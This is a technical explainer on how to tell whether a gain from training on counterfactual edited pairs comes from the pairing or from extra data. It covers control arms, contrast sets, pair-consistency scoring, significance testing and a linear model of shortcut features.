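# Testing whether a training gain comes from counterfactual pairs or from extra data

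## Why a gain from counterfactual pairs is ambiguous

A counterfactual pair consists of an example and an edited copy that differ in one chosen respect, each with its correct label. Researchers train language models on such pairs hoping the models will learn what the edit changes and ignore the rest. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give an example from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. In the premise, a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. In the hypothesis, the two children near the lady are "eating something", which follows from the premise, so the correct label is entailment. Changing "eating" to "drinking" changes the correct label to contradiction. Since only the verb differs, a model that labels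 both versions correctly must have used the verb.

Training on counterfactual pairs also means training on more examples, and models tend to improve with more examples of almost any kind. A higher score afterwards may therefore come entirely from the extra examples, not from their being paired.

The seed example is the original member of a pair, and the edited example is the changed version. Turning "eating" into "drinking" is a label-flipping edit because it changes the correct answer. Turning "children" into "kids" would be a label-preserving edit because the hypothesis would still follow. Joshi and He point out that label-preserving edits discourage a model from reacting to changes that do not matter, while label-flipping edits discourage it from overlooking changes that do. Writing "three children" for "two children" would also make the hypothesis false, but by changing a number instead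 of the verb. Joshi and He distinguish six such types of edit: changes of negation, changes of quantity, swaps of single words, insertions, deletions and replacements of whole phrases.

### Shortcuts, and why an edited copy should weaken them

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, and may fail elsewhere. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) describes linear classifiers, models that give each word a weight and add up the weights, trained to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. "Horror" was among the most negative words and "romance" among the most positive, although both name genres, not opinions. A rule that relies on "horror" can do well on other reviews from the same collection, but it doesn't help with reviews of kitchen appliances and counts against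 a favourable review of a horror film. Researchers therefore also use an out-of-distribution test, which uses examples from a different source than the training data.

Suppose an editor rewrites a negative horror review as a positive one, under instructions to change only what is necessary. The word "horror" stays and the label flips. For example, if 100 seed reviews contain the word and 80 of them are negative, their edited copies add another 100 reviews with the word, of which 80 are positive. The combined set then has 100 negative and 100 positive reviews containing "horror", so the word no longer predicts the label. The same happens with any starting split, because if a share *p* of the seeds with the word are negative, a share 1 − *p* of the copies are, and the average is always one half. But the editor has to remove "awful", so that word remains only in the negative member of the pair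 and still predicts the label.

The cancellation is exact only if every seed gets one flipped copy and the editors leave the genre word unchanged. An advantage is that nobody needs to know in advance that "horror" was a shortcut.

Shortcuts also occur outside film reviews and simple classifiers, including in current systems. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, cite earlier work on a large NLI dataset in which the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in an entailment example, for reasons unrelated to entailment. *ROM* (2026) presents a method for detecting when a reasoning model has solved a problem and further attempts are redundant. Most of the original training responses were correct at the first attempt, so a detector could learn to rely on an attempt's position instead of whether the solution was sufficient.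 To prevent this, *ROM* adds responses in which a wrong attempt comes before a right one. Where the first attempt was already right, another language model rewrote it into a plausible solution with a different answer. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) creates shortcuts deliberately. In one setting of an occupation task, 95% of the attorneys in the training data are men, compared with 5% of the paralegals.

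### The tasks and datasets

Four datasets recur in the main experiments. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, usually called IMDb, has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, and the task is to label each review positive or negative.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs for NLI. Workers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction).

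*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, a collection of 433,000 pairs for the same task. The pairs come from ten genres of written and spoken English, including telephone calls and fiction. SNLI's premises are nearly all photo captions, so MNLI is a natural out-of-distribution test for models trained on SNLI.

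*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) has 16,000 yes/no questions that people had typed into Google, each matched with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer.

Later, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired crowd workers to edit copies of IMDb reviews and SNLI sentence pairs to fit a different label, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, had workers change a few words in BoolQ questions to flip the answer, which turned 4,000 seed questions into 17,000. The models in these early experiments were mostly classifiers such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are very small by present standards.

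### Six rival explanations

Suppose a team has 1,000 seed examples, adds one edited copy of each, retrains its model and sees a better score. The team hopes the pairs weakened a shortcut, but it has also changed at least six other things.

The most obvious is size, since the model now trains on 2,000 examples instead of 1,000. In practice the increase can be much larger. Kaushik and colleagues collected four edits for every SNLI seed (two of the hypothesis, two of the premise), which increased the training set from about 1,700 examples to 8,300.

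Edits also add vocabulary, because an editor who removes a phrase has to replace it with another. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) counted 21,500 distinct four-word sequences in the seeds from that same SNLI material and 42,500 in the full set with edits. A model trained on the full set might do better simply because it has seen more of the phrases in the test.

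Label-flipping edits can also change the balance of labels. About 62% of BoolQ's training questions have the answer "yes". If every seed gets one flipped copy, the share falls to 50%, and a model that had leaned towards "yes" will lean less. This can raise or lower the score, depending on the balance in the test set, even if the model reads the passage no better. To guard against this, Khashabi and colleagues kept the ratio of "yes" to "no" questions at 0.55 whenever they drew a training subset.

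New examples often come from new writers, who have their own habits of phrasing. The edits in the final IMDb and SNLI sets came from 518 crowd workers, not from the people who wrote the original film reviews. Gardner and colleagues list the writing styles of small groups of annotators among the known sources of bias in datasets, so a change of writers could plausibly help or hurt by itself. The concern is stronger when a larger language model produces the training data, because the smaller model may be picking up the larger one's abilities, which is known as distillation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) acknowledges this about its own experiments, in which models learn to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their behaviour. The data came from a much more capable model, so any improvement might just be distillation.

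Adding counterfactual pairs also increases the number of training updates, which is easier to overlook. A model usually passes over its training set a fixed number of times and updates its weights after each small batch, so a larger set means more updates. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT in batches of 16 for up to 20 passes, which allows about 1,250 updates with 1,000 examples and 2,500 with 2,000. If the model trained on the smaller set was still improving when training stopped, part of the gain would come from the longer training alone.

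Finally, adding pairs may make the training set more like the test set. Researchers often evaluate with a paired perturbation test, which reports pair consistency, the share of pairs on which a model gets both members right. Half of such a test is edited text, so a model trained on edited text may have an advantage over one trained on seeds alone. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original film reviews from revised ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the SNLI edits it did about as well as always choosing the larger class. The concern is therefore greater for the film reviews, though a classifier's failure to find a difference does not prove that there is none.

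Some datasets add their own confounds. Workers who edited BoolQ questions had instructions to keep editing until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in the right answer. Not every question reached that point, but the edited questions presumably differ from ordinary ones in being harder for that model, as well as in being edits.

None of these explanations excludes the others, and several could hold at once. The raw gain is one number and cannot separate them.

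### Arms and effects

Researchers can resolve this ambiguity by training several models that differ only in their training sets and comparing their scores. Each model is one arm of the experiment. The seed-only arm is trained on the seed examples alone, and the paired arm is trained on the seeds and their edited copies. The other two arms are controls. The ordinary-data arm gets as many examples as the paired arm, all of them unedited. The broken-pair arm gets seed and edited examples, but no two come from the same pair. Matching the paired arm's size therefore requires twice as many pairs. With 2,000 pairs, for example, researchers can use the seeds from 1,000 and the edited copies from the other 1,000.

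| Arm | Unedited examples | Edited examples | Total | Complete pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-only | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ordinary-data | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Broken-pair | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Paired | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Three subtractions then give three quantities:

- volume effect = score of the ordinary-data arm − score of the seed-only arm
- edit effect = score of the paired arm − score of the ordinary-data arm
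- pairing effect = score of the paired arm − score of the broken-pair arm

The raw gain, which is the difference between the paired arm and the seed-only arm, is the sum of the volume effect and the edit effect. The edit effect is itself the sum of the pairing effect and the difference between the broken-pair arm and the ordinary-data arm, which comes from having edited text in the training set at all. All three effects depend on the test used, so an edit effect that is positive on a paired perturbation test could be negative on an out-of-distribution test.

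How much we can learn from the subtractions depends on what the arms share. An ordinary-data arm of equal size matches the paired arm in number of examples and, with the same batches and passes, in number of updates. It does not by itself match the paired arm's writers, label balance or resemblance to an edited test, and its vocabulary doesn't quite match either. Huang and colleagues counted 60,200 distinct four-word sequences in a set of ordinary SNLI examples and 42,500 in an edited set of the same size, so the control has an advantage in variety. The broken-pair arm has the same proportion of edited text as the paired arm, and careful sampling can match the writers and labels too. But it covers 2,000 different seeds where the paired arm covers 1,000, which may favour the broken-pair arm.

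*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) holds much more fixed. It addresses a similar attribution problem, though not with edited pairs. Its control arms use the same prompts, answer vocabulary, number of rows, data order, optimizer and update budget as the main arm, and differ only in the answer attached to each prompt.

The edit effect is easy to confuse with the pairing effect. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the seed-only arm scores 70, the ordinary-data arm 74, and the broken-pair and paired arms 77 each. The raw gain is 7 points, of which the volume effect is 4 and the edit effect 3. The paired arm beat the ordinary-data arm in a fair comparison, but the pairing effect is zero. Edited examples did just as well when separated from their seeds, so there is no evidence that having both members of a pair mattered. The 3 points may have come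 from the editors' style, a shift in the labels, or the similarity between edited training text and an edited test.

The pairing effect can also be positive when the edit effect is negative. If the seed-only, ordinary-data, broken-pair and paired arms score 70, 76, 72 and 75, the pairing effect is 3 points and the edit effect is −1. Keeping the pairs together helped, but the team would have done better to collect 1,000 fresh examples, assuming they cost the same as edits. The edit effect is useful for deciding how to spend an annotation budget, while the pairing effect is needed to support a claim that the model learned from the contrast between "eating" and "drinking".

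## How a paired perturbation test is built and scored

The volume, edit and pairing effects are differences between scores, so they are only as reliable as the test that produces those scores. The main template for paired perturbation tests is the contrast set, which Gardner and colleagues introduced in 2020. A contrast set is an example from an existing test set together with one or more edited versions of it, most of which have a different correct answer from the original.

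### Building the pairs

The first step in building the test is to choose which feature to edit. Gardner and colleagues advise dataset creators to list the phenomena the dataset should cover, then edit a sample of test examples to target them. In MATRES, one of their ten datasets, a model has to decide which of two events happened first. Changing "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked" reverses the order of the events. Because they recorded what each edit changed, they could report accuracy by type of edit instead of only an average. A model got 66.5% of examples right when the edit rearranged the order in which the text mentions the events, and 60.0% when it changed a conjunction such as "before".

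The edit should leave everything else unchanged, including any shortcuts. An edited horror review must still be a horror review, or the test cannot show whether the model relies on the genre. Gardner and colleagues also kept models out of the writing process. If editors select the edits that one model gets wrong, the test mostly reflects that model's weaknesses.

Some subjects don't allow a single clean change. *MamaBench* (2026), a set of 217 pairs of patient narratives in maternal and child health, changes as few details as possible to shift the diagnosis, for example by substituting a symptom or making the case more severe. But Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues point out in *MamaReason* (2026) that the two narratives can still differ in several observations. A model that diagnoses both patients correctly has responded to the evidence, but the score doesn't show which part of it.

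Logic puzzles allow more control. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) uses problems with a translation into formal logic. A program changes one operator, such as "less than" to "greater than", and a solver computes the new answer. A language model then rewrites only the affected sentence so that, for example, the blue book is to the left of the yellow book instead of to the right. The method needs a formal translation, and the rewriting can introduce errors, although a human check of a sample found few.

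Someone other than the editor should verify the new label, because the editor already knows the intended answer. Khashabi and colleagues asked three workers to answer each edited BoolQ question with "yes", "no" or "cannot be inferred", and dropped questions without a consistent majority answer. These workers saw all versions of a question together, so in a second round annotators answered each version on its own. Where labels require expertise, checking every pair may cost too much. For *MedEinst* (2026), four physicians examined a random sample of 1,500 of the 5,383 pairs of clinical narratives, and 96.1% of the sample met the standards for diagnoses and minimal edits. Label errors do more damage here than in an ordinary test, because if 2% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model could fail as many as 4% of the pairs.

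Label-preserving edits need checking too, since a careless paraphrase can change the answer. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) describes how two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Pro, screened the edits in a test of French inputs for any difference relevant to the task. Both models may miss the same differences, so having a person check some of the pairs would still be worthwhile.

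Test pairs must also stay separate from training pairs. If a seed example is in the training set and its edited copy is in the test set, a model may repeat the answer it memorised for the seed. Dividing the seeds first and keeping all versions of each seed on the same side prevents this. Sion (2026) did this in *Before the Choice*, assigning each family of 16 related puzzles as a whole to training, validation or test. Training and test pairs may still share editors and edit types, so it is worth also testing on unseen edit types.

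### How far models fell on contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. Researchers familiar with each dataset, in most cases its creators, wrote the edits by hand. A typical edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples would take 17 to 50 hours. The models were at or near the best available in 2020, and all ten did worse on the edited examples than on the original tests. The drops ranged from 4.6 points on PERSPECTRUM to 25.7 on DROP.

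| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support or oppose a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP | Count, compare or calculate from a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

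The last column gives the percentage of contrast sets in which the model got every example right, including the original. It isn't comparable between datasets, because the sets differ in size. The 70 BoolQ sets contain 339 edited questions, so a model has to answer nearly six questions correctly, on average, to get credit for one set. If it were right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get credit for only about 74% of sets (0.95⁶). The IMDb and PERSPECTRUM sets have one edit each, so for them the measure is the same as pair consistency.

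Edited examples might be harder or contain more mistakes. To check, Gardner and colleagues took the test themselves on four datasets, with nobody answering examples they had written. They scored 94.3% on original IMDb reviews and 93.9% on edited ones. Their largest drop was 6.8 points, on a reading dataset where the model's score fell by 15.1. Extra difficulty may therefore explain part of some drops, but not most of them.

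Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set is better at exposing a failure than at confirming a success. A wrong answer after a small edit shows that the model doesn't follow the correct rule near that example, but right answers show only that it handled the few edits somebody thought of.

### Scoring both members together

One of the ten models was a grammar parser, which had to attach a phrase to either a verb or a noun. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" describes the talks. If the phrase is changed to "with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The parser got 64.7% of the original attachments right and 46.0% of the edited ones, but it got both right in only 17.3% of the pairs. It usually attached the phrase the same way whatever the phrase contained.

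Accuracy can make a model that overlooks the edited feature look partly successful. On label-flipping pairs with two possible answers, such a model gives both members the same answer, which is right for one and wrong for the other, so its accuracy is 50% and its pair consistency is 0%. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), a test of misogyny detection in mixed Hindi and English, reports pair consistency for this reason.

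Accuracy limits pair consistency without determining it. Let *a* be the share of seed examples a model gets right and *b* the share of edited examples. Pair consistency cannot exceed the smaller of the two, since a pair counts only if both members are right. It is lowest when the errors on seeds and the errors on edited examples never fall in the same pair. They then spoil a share (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) of the pairs, which leaves *a* + *b* − 1. So:

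max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ pair consistency ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

A model that is right on 80% of the seeds and 80% of the edited examples can have a pair consistency from 60% to 80%. With 100 pairs, it gets 20 seeds and 20 edited examples wrong. These errors affect 20 pairs if they always coincide and 40 if they never do. If the errors were independent, pair consistency would be 64%.

The limits apply only when both accuracies come from the same pairs. The IMDb figures in the table imply a minimum of 78.0%, slightly above the reported 77.8%, so the 93.8% presumably comes from a different set of original reviews.

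Zhang and Beheshti (2026) applied joint scoring to recent language models in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*. Each pair has two clinical notes, one of which contains an error, such as the wrong organism given as the cause of an infection. The model sees one note at a time and decides whether it contains an error. They tested 15 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of pairs in English, Chinese and Japanese, using two prompts and two ways of generating the output.

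Thirteen of the 15 models got both notes right in fewer than 25% of pairs on average, which is worse than tossing a coin for each note. The best, Qwen 3-32B, reached 28.0%. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94.2% of the notes that had errors but cleared only 7.2% of the correct ones, and its pair consistency was 4.6%.

F1, the usual summary measure, did not show this. It combines the share of errors a model finds with the share of its warnings that are justified. On balanced data, a model that reports an error in every note has an F1 of 0.67 and a pair consistency of zero. On the largest English set, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest pair consistencies. These models are fairly small by 2026 standards, and stronger ones may do much better. Zhang and Beheshti also ran GPT-5 mini on that set. It got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs, compared with 24.3% for the best open-weight model.

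Joint scores also help identify the kind of error a model makes. *SUP-MIMIC* (2026) includes pairs in which one patient has a given diagnosis and the other does not. GPT-4o was right about 68% of the patients but about both members of only 37% of the pairs. This is close to the lowest pair consistency possible at 68% accuracy, which is 36%. The model got both patients wrong in about 1% of pairs and gave them the same answer in the remaining 62%.

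The 25% benchmark for guessing assumes that the two guesses are independent. If a model's two guesses always differ, it gets both right half the time. Sion had planned to use 25% as the threshold in an experiment on pairs of puzzles, but simulated guessers that had no information and always gave opposite answers passed it every time. The revised analysis instead compared accuracy on single puzzles with 50%. Likewise, GPT-5 mini's 42.3% would not by itself rule out guessing, but guessing would not produce its 69% average accuracy over the two kinds of note.

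### Why the test needs label-preserving edits

A model can score well on a test made up only of label-flipping pairs by changing its answer after any edit. Suppose a model calls an NLI example an entailment if the important words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise, and a contradiction otherwise. It would correctly switch to contradiction when "eating" became "drinking", but it would also wrongly switch when "children" became "kids".

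For example, a model might get 90% of the seeds right and reverse its answer after every edit. Its pair consistency would be 90% on label-flipping pairs with two possible answers and 0% on label-preserving pairs. A model with the same seed accuracy that ignored every edit would score 0% on the label-flipping pairs and 90% on the label-preserving ones. Both models would average 45% over equal numbers of the two kinds, so researchers should report the two results separately.

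Thatikonda and colleagues used both kinds of edit on FOLIO, a set of logical reasoning problems. After a single label-preserving edit, Gemma3-27B's accuracy was 3.6 points higher than on the original problems. After a single label-flipping edit, it was 23.3 points lower, and the model still gave the original answer 27.5% of the time. A test with only label-preserving edits would have made Gemma3-27B look robust. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by almost as much after a label-flipping edit, 22.7 points, but it gave the original answer in only 15.9% of cases. The researchers suggest that Qwen3-4B may have had trouble with the reasoning rather than repeating a familiar answer.

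Joint scoring is also useful for label-preserving edits. In another experiment by Thatikonda and colleagues, one such edit moved Gemma3-27B's accuracy on FOLIO only from 81.2% to 82.1%, but the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 16% of the edited problems. The gains and losses nearly cancelled in the average, but each of these pairs counts as a failure under pair consistency.

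*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies the same idea to mathematical word problems in 11 languages. One edit changes a number so that the old answer becomes wrong, and the other paraphrases the question. For the number edit, the paper measures how often a model still gives the old answer. A low rate shows that the model reacted to the change, but not that it found the new answer, which pair consistency requires.

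### Comparing two arms on the same pairs

Suppose we test a model from the paired arm and a model from the control arm on the same 500 pairs, with the following invented results. "Right" means the model answered both members of a pair correctly.

| | Control arm right | Control arm wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired arm right | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Paired arm wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 370 | 130 | 500 |

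Pair consistency is 80% for the paired arm and 74% for the control. McNemar's test (1947) is the usual way to judge such a difference. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes its use for comparing two classifiers on the same examples.

The test ignores the 340 pairs that both arms got right and the 70 that both got wrong, because they don't favour either arm. That leaves 90 pairs. If the arms were equally good, each should win about 45 of them, give or take chance. The statistic is the squared difference between the wins, divided by their total:

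(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

Chance alone would produce a value of 10 or more about once in 600 tests.

The number of pairs on which the arms disagree can be small even when the test is fairly large. Adewuyi and colleagues compared two ways of getting a diagnosis from their model on the 217 pairs of *MamaBench*. In one, the model answered directly. In the other, it reasoned first, and if it ran out of room before answering, a program took the last diagnosis the model had settled on. The second method gained 27 pairs and lost 14, a net advantage of 6.0 points. The methods differed on only those 41 pairs, and an exact McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.06, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

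### From two trained models to two training methods

A value of 10 is good evidence that the two trained models differ, but not that counterfactual pairs make better training data than the control set, because two models trained on the same data also differ. Chance affects the order in which a model sees its examples, usually some of its starting weights, and often which seeds go into the training set, so the paired arm may have done better through luck.

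To find out, a team has to train each arm several times. If single runs vary with a standard deviation *s*, and each arm has *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

*s* × √(2/*n*)

Suppose the average difference is again 6 points, with five runs per arm. If the standard deviation across runs is 2 points, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points and the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 9 points. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the standard error is about 3.2 and the interval runs from about −1 to 13, so the control may be just as good. McNemar's test on one run from each arm could give a value of 10 in either case.

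Khashabi and colleagues drew five random training subsets for each condition and reported the average with its standard deviation. This captures variation from both the choice of training examples and the training process. *Block-regularized 5×2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms* (2023) adapts McNemar's test to compare training methods, splitting the data in half five times and training on each half in turn. With counterfactual pairs, all versions of a seed would have to stay in the same half.

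Scores can vary widely even without retraining. On one set of English notes, Zhang and Beheshti found that the pair consistency of Llama 3.1-70B ranged from 9.0% to 45.2%, depending on the prompt and how the output was generated. Both arms therefore need the same prompts and generation settings, ideally several of each.

The choice of test pairs is another source of uncertainty, which researchers can estimate by resampling. For the invented test, a program would draw 500 pairs at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference between the arms. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the differences would run from about 2.3 to 9.7 points. Adewuyi and colleagues repeated this resampling 20,000 times and found an interval of 0.5 to 11.5 points around their 6.0-point advantage. The interval doesn't cover variation between training runs, because they ran the final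 training stage, reinforcement learning, only once.

The program has to draw both members of a pair together. If several pairs come from the same seed, it has to draw the whole cluster, because a model that misreads the seed may fail on all of them. One of the sets Zhang and Beheshti used has 190 pairs but only 105 distinct correct notes, so misjudging one note can make a model fail on several pairs.

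Suppose the 500 invented pairs came from 125 seeds with four edits each. In the extreme case, all four pairs from a seed would always have the same outcome, so the test would contain only 125 independent observations. The interval for the 6-point difference would then widen to about −1.4 to 13.4, and the correct McNemar's statistic would be 2.5 instead of 10. Real clusters usually fall between this case and full independence. Resampling whole clusters accounts for the correlation within them without a separate estimate of it. The same procedure can also resample the training runs, although five runs per arm give only a rough estimate of how much runs vary.

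Researchers should report the score of every run. The best of five runs scores about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on average. If the standard deviation is 5 points, a team that compares its best paired run with a typical control run would see an advantage of nearly 6 points even if the two training sets were equally good.

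## How edited pairs change what a model can learn

If a paired arm reliably outscores an ordinary-data arm of the same size, the edited copies must supply something that extra ordinary examples do not. Joshi and He use a small mathematical model to explain what that could be and how edited pairs can also make a classifier worse. The model's assumptions are far simpler than real text, but its results are exact.

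### One robust feature and one shortcut

Each example in the model has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a few numerical features. Some features are shortcuts, such as genre in a film review. The others, such as how favourable the wording is, are robust, meaning that they have the same relationship with the label everywhere. Every feature equals *y* times its strength μ, plus independent noise with variance 1. A feature with μ = 1 therefore averages +1 in positive examples and −1 in negative ones.

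The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and a total above zero counts as a prediction of +1. Least squares picks the weights that bring the total closest to *y*, measured by the average squared error. With unlimited ordinary data, the weights are:

*w* = μ / (1 + ‖μ‖²)

Here μ is the list of all the strengths, and ‖μ‖² is the sum of their squares. With one robust feature and one shortcut, both of strength 1, the sum is 2 and each feature gets a weight of 1/3.

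To see why, call the robust feature *r* and the shortcut *s*. The average of *r*² is 2, of which 1 comes from the label and 1 from the noise, and the same is true of *s*². The average of *r* × *s* is 1 because both features follow the label. Each feature's average product with *y* is also 1. Least squares requires each feature to have the same average product with the classifier's total as with the label, which gives two equations:

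2*w*ᵣ + *w*ₛ = 1

*w*ᵣ + 2*w*ₛ = 1

The solution weights the two features equally, at (1/3, 1/3), because they behave identically in the training data. A classifier that used only the robust feature would have weights of (1/2, 0). Adding ordinary examples doesn't move the weights closer to (1/2, 0), because it only makes the sample averages more precise.

Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, also argue that, in machine learning generally, more data from a single biased source cannot separate causes from correlations. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, work through a version of this for single words. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the people collecting them discard a share *q* of the negative ones that contain it and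 draw again. Among the remaining reviews with "amazing", the positive share is 1/(2 − *q*). If *q* is one half, that share is two thirds. With 100 such reviews, the observed share will usually be within about 9 points of two thirds, and with 10,000 within 1 point, so a larger dataset makes the shortcut more dependable.

### What the edits cancel

Counterfactual augmentation adds an edited copy of every example. Joshi and He's edit shifts the robust feature *r* by 2, to the average of the opposite class, and reverses the label, but leaves the shortcut *s* unchanged. In the copies of positive examples, *r* averages −1 and the label is −1, but *s* still averages +1.

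| Average of | Seeds | Edited copies | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* × *y* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *s* × *y* | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| *r* × *s* | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| *r*² | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *s*² | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The shortcut's relationships with the label and the robust feature both cancel. The equations become 2*w*ᵣ = 1 and 2*w*ₛ = 0, so the weights are (1/2, 0). This is the same cancellation as with "horror" in the film reviews.

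The two sets of weights imply these accuracies on unedited test examples:

| Shortcut in the test data | Ordinary data | With edited copies |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Unrelated to the label | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| Reversed | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The edits lower the score by 8 points on examples where the shortcut still works and raise it by 34 points where the shortcut reverses. A team that tested only on examples from the training source would find a negative edit effect, even though the edits had worked as intended.

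### When editors overlook part of what matters

Real text usually has more than one robust feature. In the example of the children and the pizza, both the verb and the number of children affect whether the hypothesis follows. Suppose the linear model has two robust features and one shortcut, all of strength 1. Training on ordinary data gives each feature a weight of 1/4. The ideal weights are 1/3 for each robust feature and 0 for the shortcut.

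If editors change only the first robust feature, the second stays the same while the label flips. Its relationship with the label then cancels out, as the shortcut's does, and the weights become (1/2, 0, 0). The classifier no longer uses the shortcut, but it also ignores the second robust feature, which is half of the evidence it should have used.

Joshi and He measure a classifier's error as the mean squared difference between its total and the ideal classifier's, on test data where the shortcut is pure noise. Training on ordinary data gives an error of about 0.104, with 1/24 from the robust features and 1/16 from the shortcut. Training on the incomplete edits gives 1/6, or about 0.167, so by this measure the edited copies made the classifier worse.

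The next table compares models trained on four different sets by their accuracy on unedited examples. In the last set, half of the copies change the first robust feature and the other half change the second.

| Training data | Weights (robust, robust, shortcut) | Shortcut as in training | Shortcut is noise | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 95.8% | 87.6% | 71.8% |
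| First robust feature edited | 1/2, 0, 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Both edited in every copy | 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| One edited in each copy, half and half | 2/7, 2/7, −1/7 | 84.1% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

Training on the incomplete edits works worse than training on ordinary data when the shortcut is noise, but better when the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses. Varying the edits recovers most of the loss. It also gives the shortcut a small negative weight, because the shortcut and the unedited robust feature both still point to the old label. Subtracting the shortcut therefore partly cancels the misleading signal from that feature.

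The type of edit in the test matters even more. On pairs that change only the first robust feature, the classifier trained on incomplete edits has a pair consistency of 68%, compared with 24% for the one trained on ordinary data. On pairs that change only the second feature, the classifier trained on incomplete edits falls to 0%, while the other stays at 24%. A team that tests on the same edit type it trained on would see the large gain and miss the loss. Joshi and He looked for this failure in real text by training on one edit type and testing on others.

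The problem also arises with methods other than least squares. In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found the same problem, which they call myopia, with Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for finding the direction that best separates two classes. In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument for cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers and language models. In a label-flipping pair, a larger weight on the edited feature improves the predictions for both texts, while a larger weight on an unedited feature improves one prediction and worsens the other. Qiu and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on swaps such as "good" for "terrible" may therefore misread "This movie is not that good".

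### How much the editors have to cover

Joshi and He also derive a threshold below which incomplete edits do worse than ordinary data. They set the squared strengths of the robust features to sum to 1, and do the same for the shortcuts. The threshold applies to *a*, the edited features' share of the robust total, and its published value is about 0.767.

The published threshold appears to be wrong. The proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features in the test data, where both still follow the label. With that correlation included, the error is 1/2 − *a*/(1 + *a*) for incomplete edits and 1/6 for ordinary data, so the threshold is *a* = 1/2. Incomplete edits can still do harm, but over a smaller range than the published one.

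Fan and colleagues instead compare the classifiers by the angle between their weights and the ideal weights. Their formula also gives one half under Joshi and He's assumptions. More generally, it implies that edits do harm when the edited features make up a smaller share of the robust signal than the robust features make up of the whole signal, with each signal measured by squared strength. The same rule determines which classifier is more accurate when the shortcuts are pure noise.

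For example, with ten robust features and two shortcuts of equal strength, the robust features have 10/12 of the signal, so editors have to cover at least nine of the ten to produce a net gain. With ten shortcuts, they break even at five. Narrow edits are therefore most likely to help where shortcuts are strong. Fan and colleagues expect edits to work well in sentiment analysis, because reviews have relatively few causal features and editors are likely to change most of them.

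### Editing the shortcut instead

A team that already knows the shortcut can use label-preserving edits, such as turning a review of a horror film into one of a romance without changing the opinion. In the three-feature model, copies that reverse only the shortcut lead to the ideal weights of (1/3, 1/3, 0), and nobody has to identify either robust feature. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* proves the underlying result for a more general causal model, where intervening on either the causal feature or the confounded one is enough to make the two independent.

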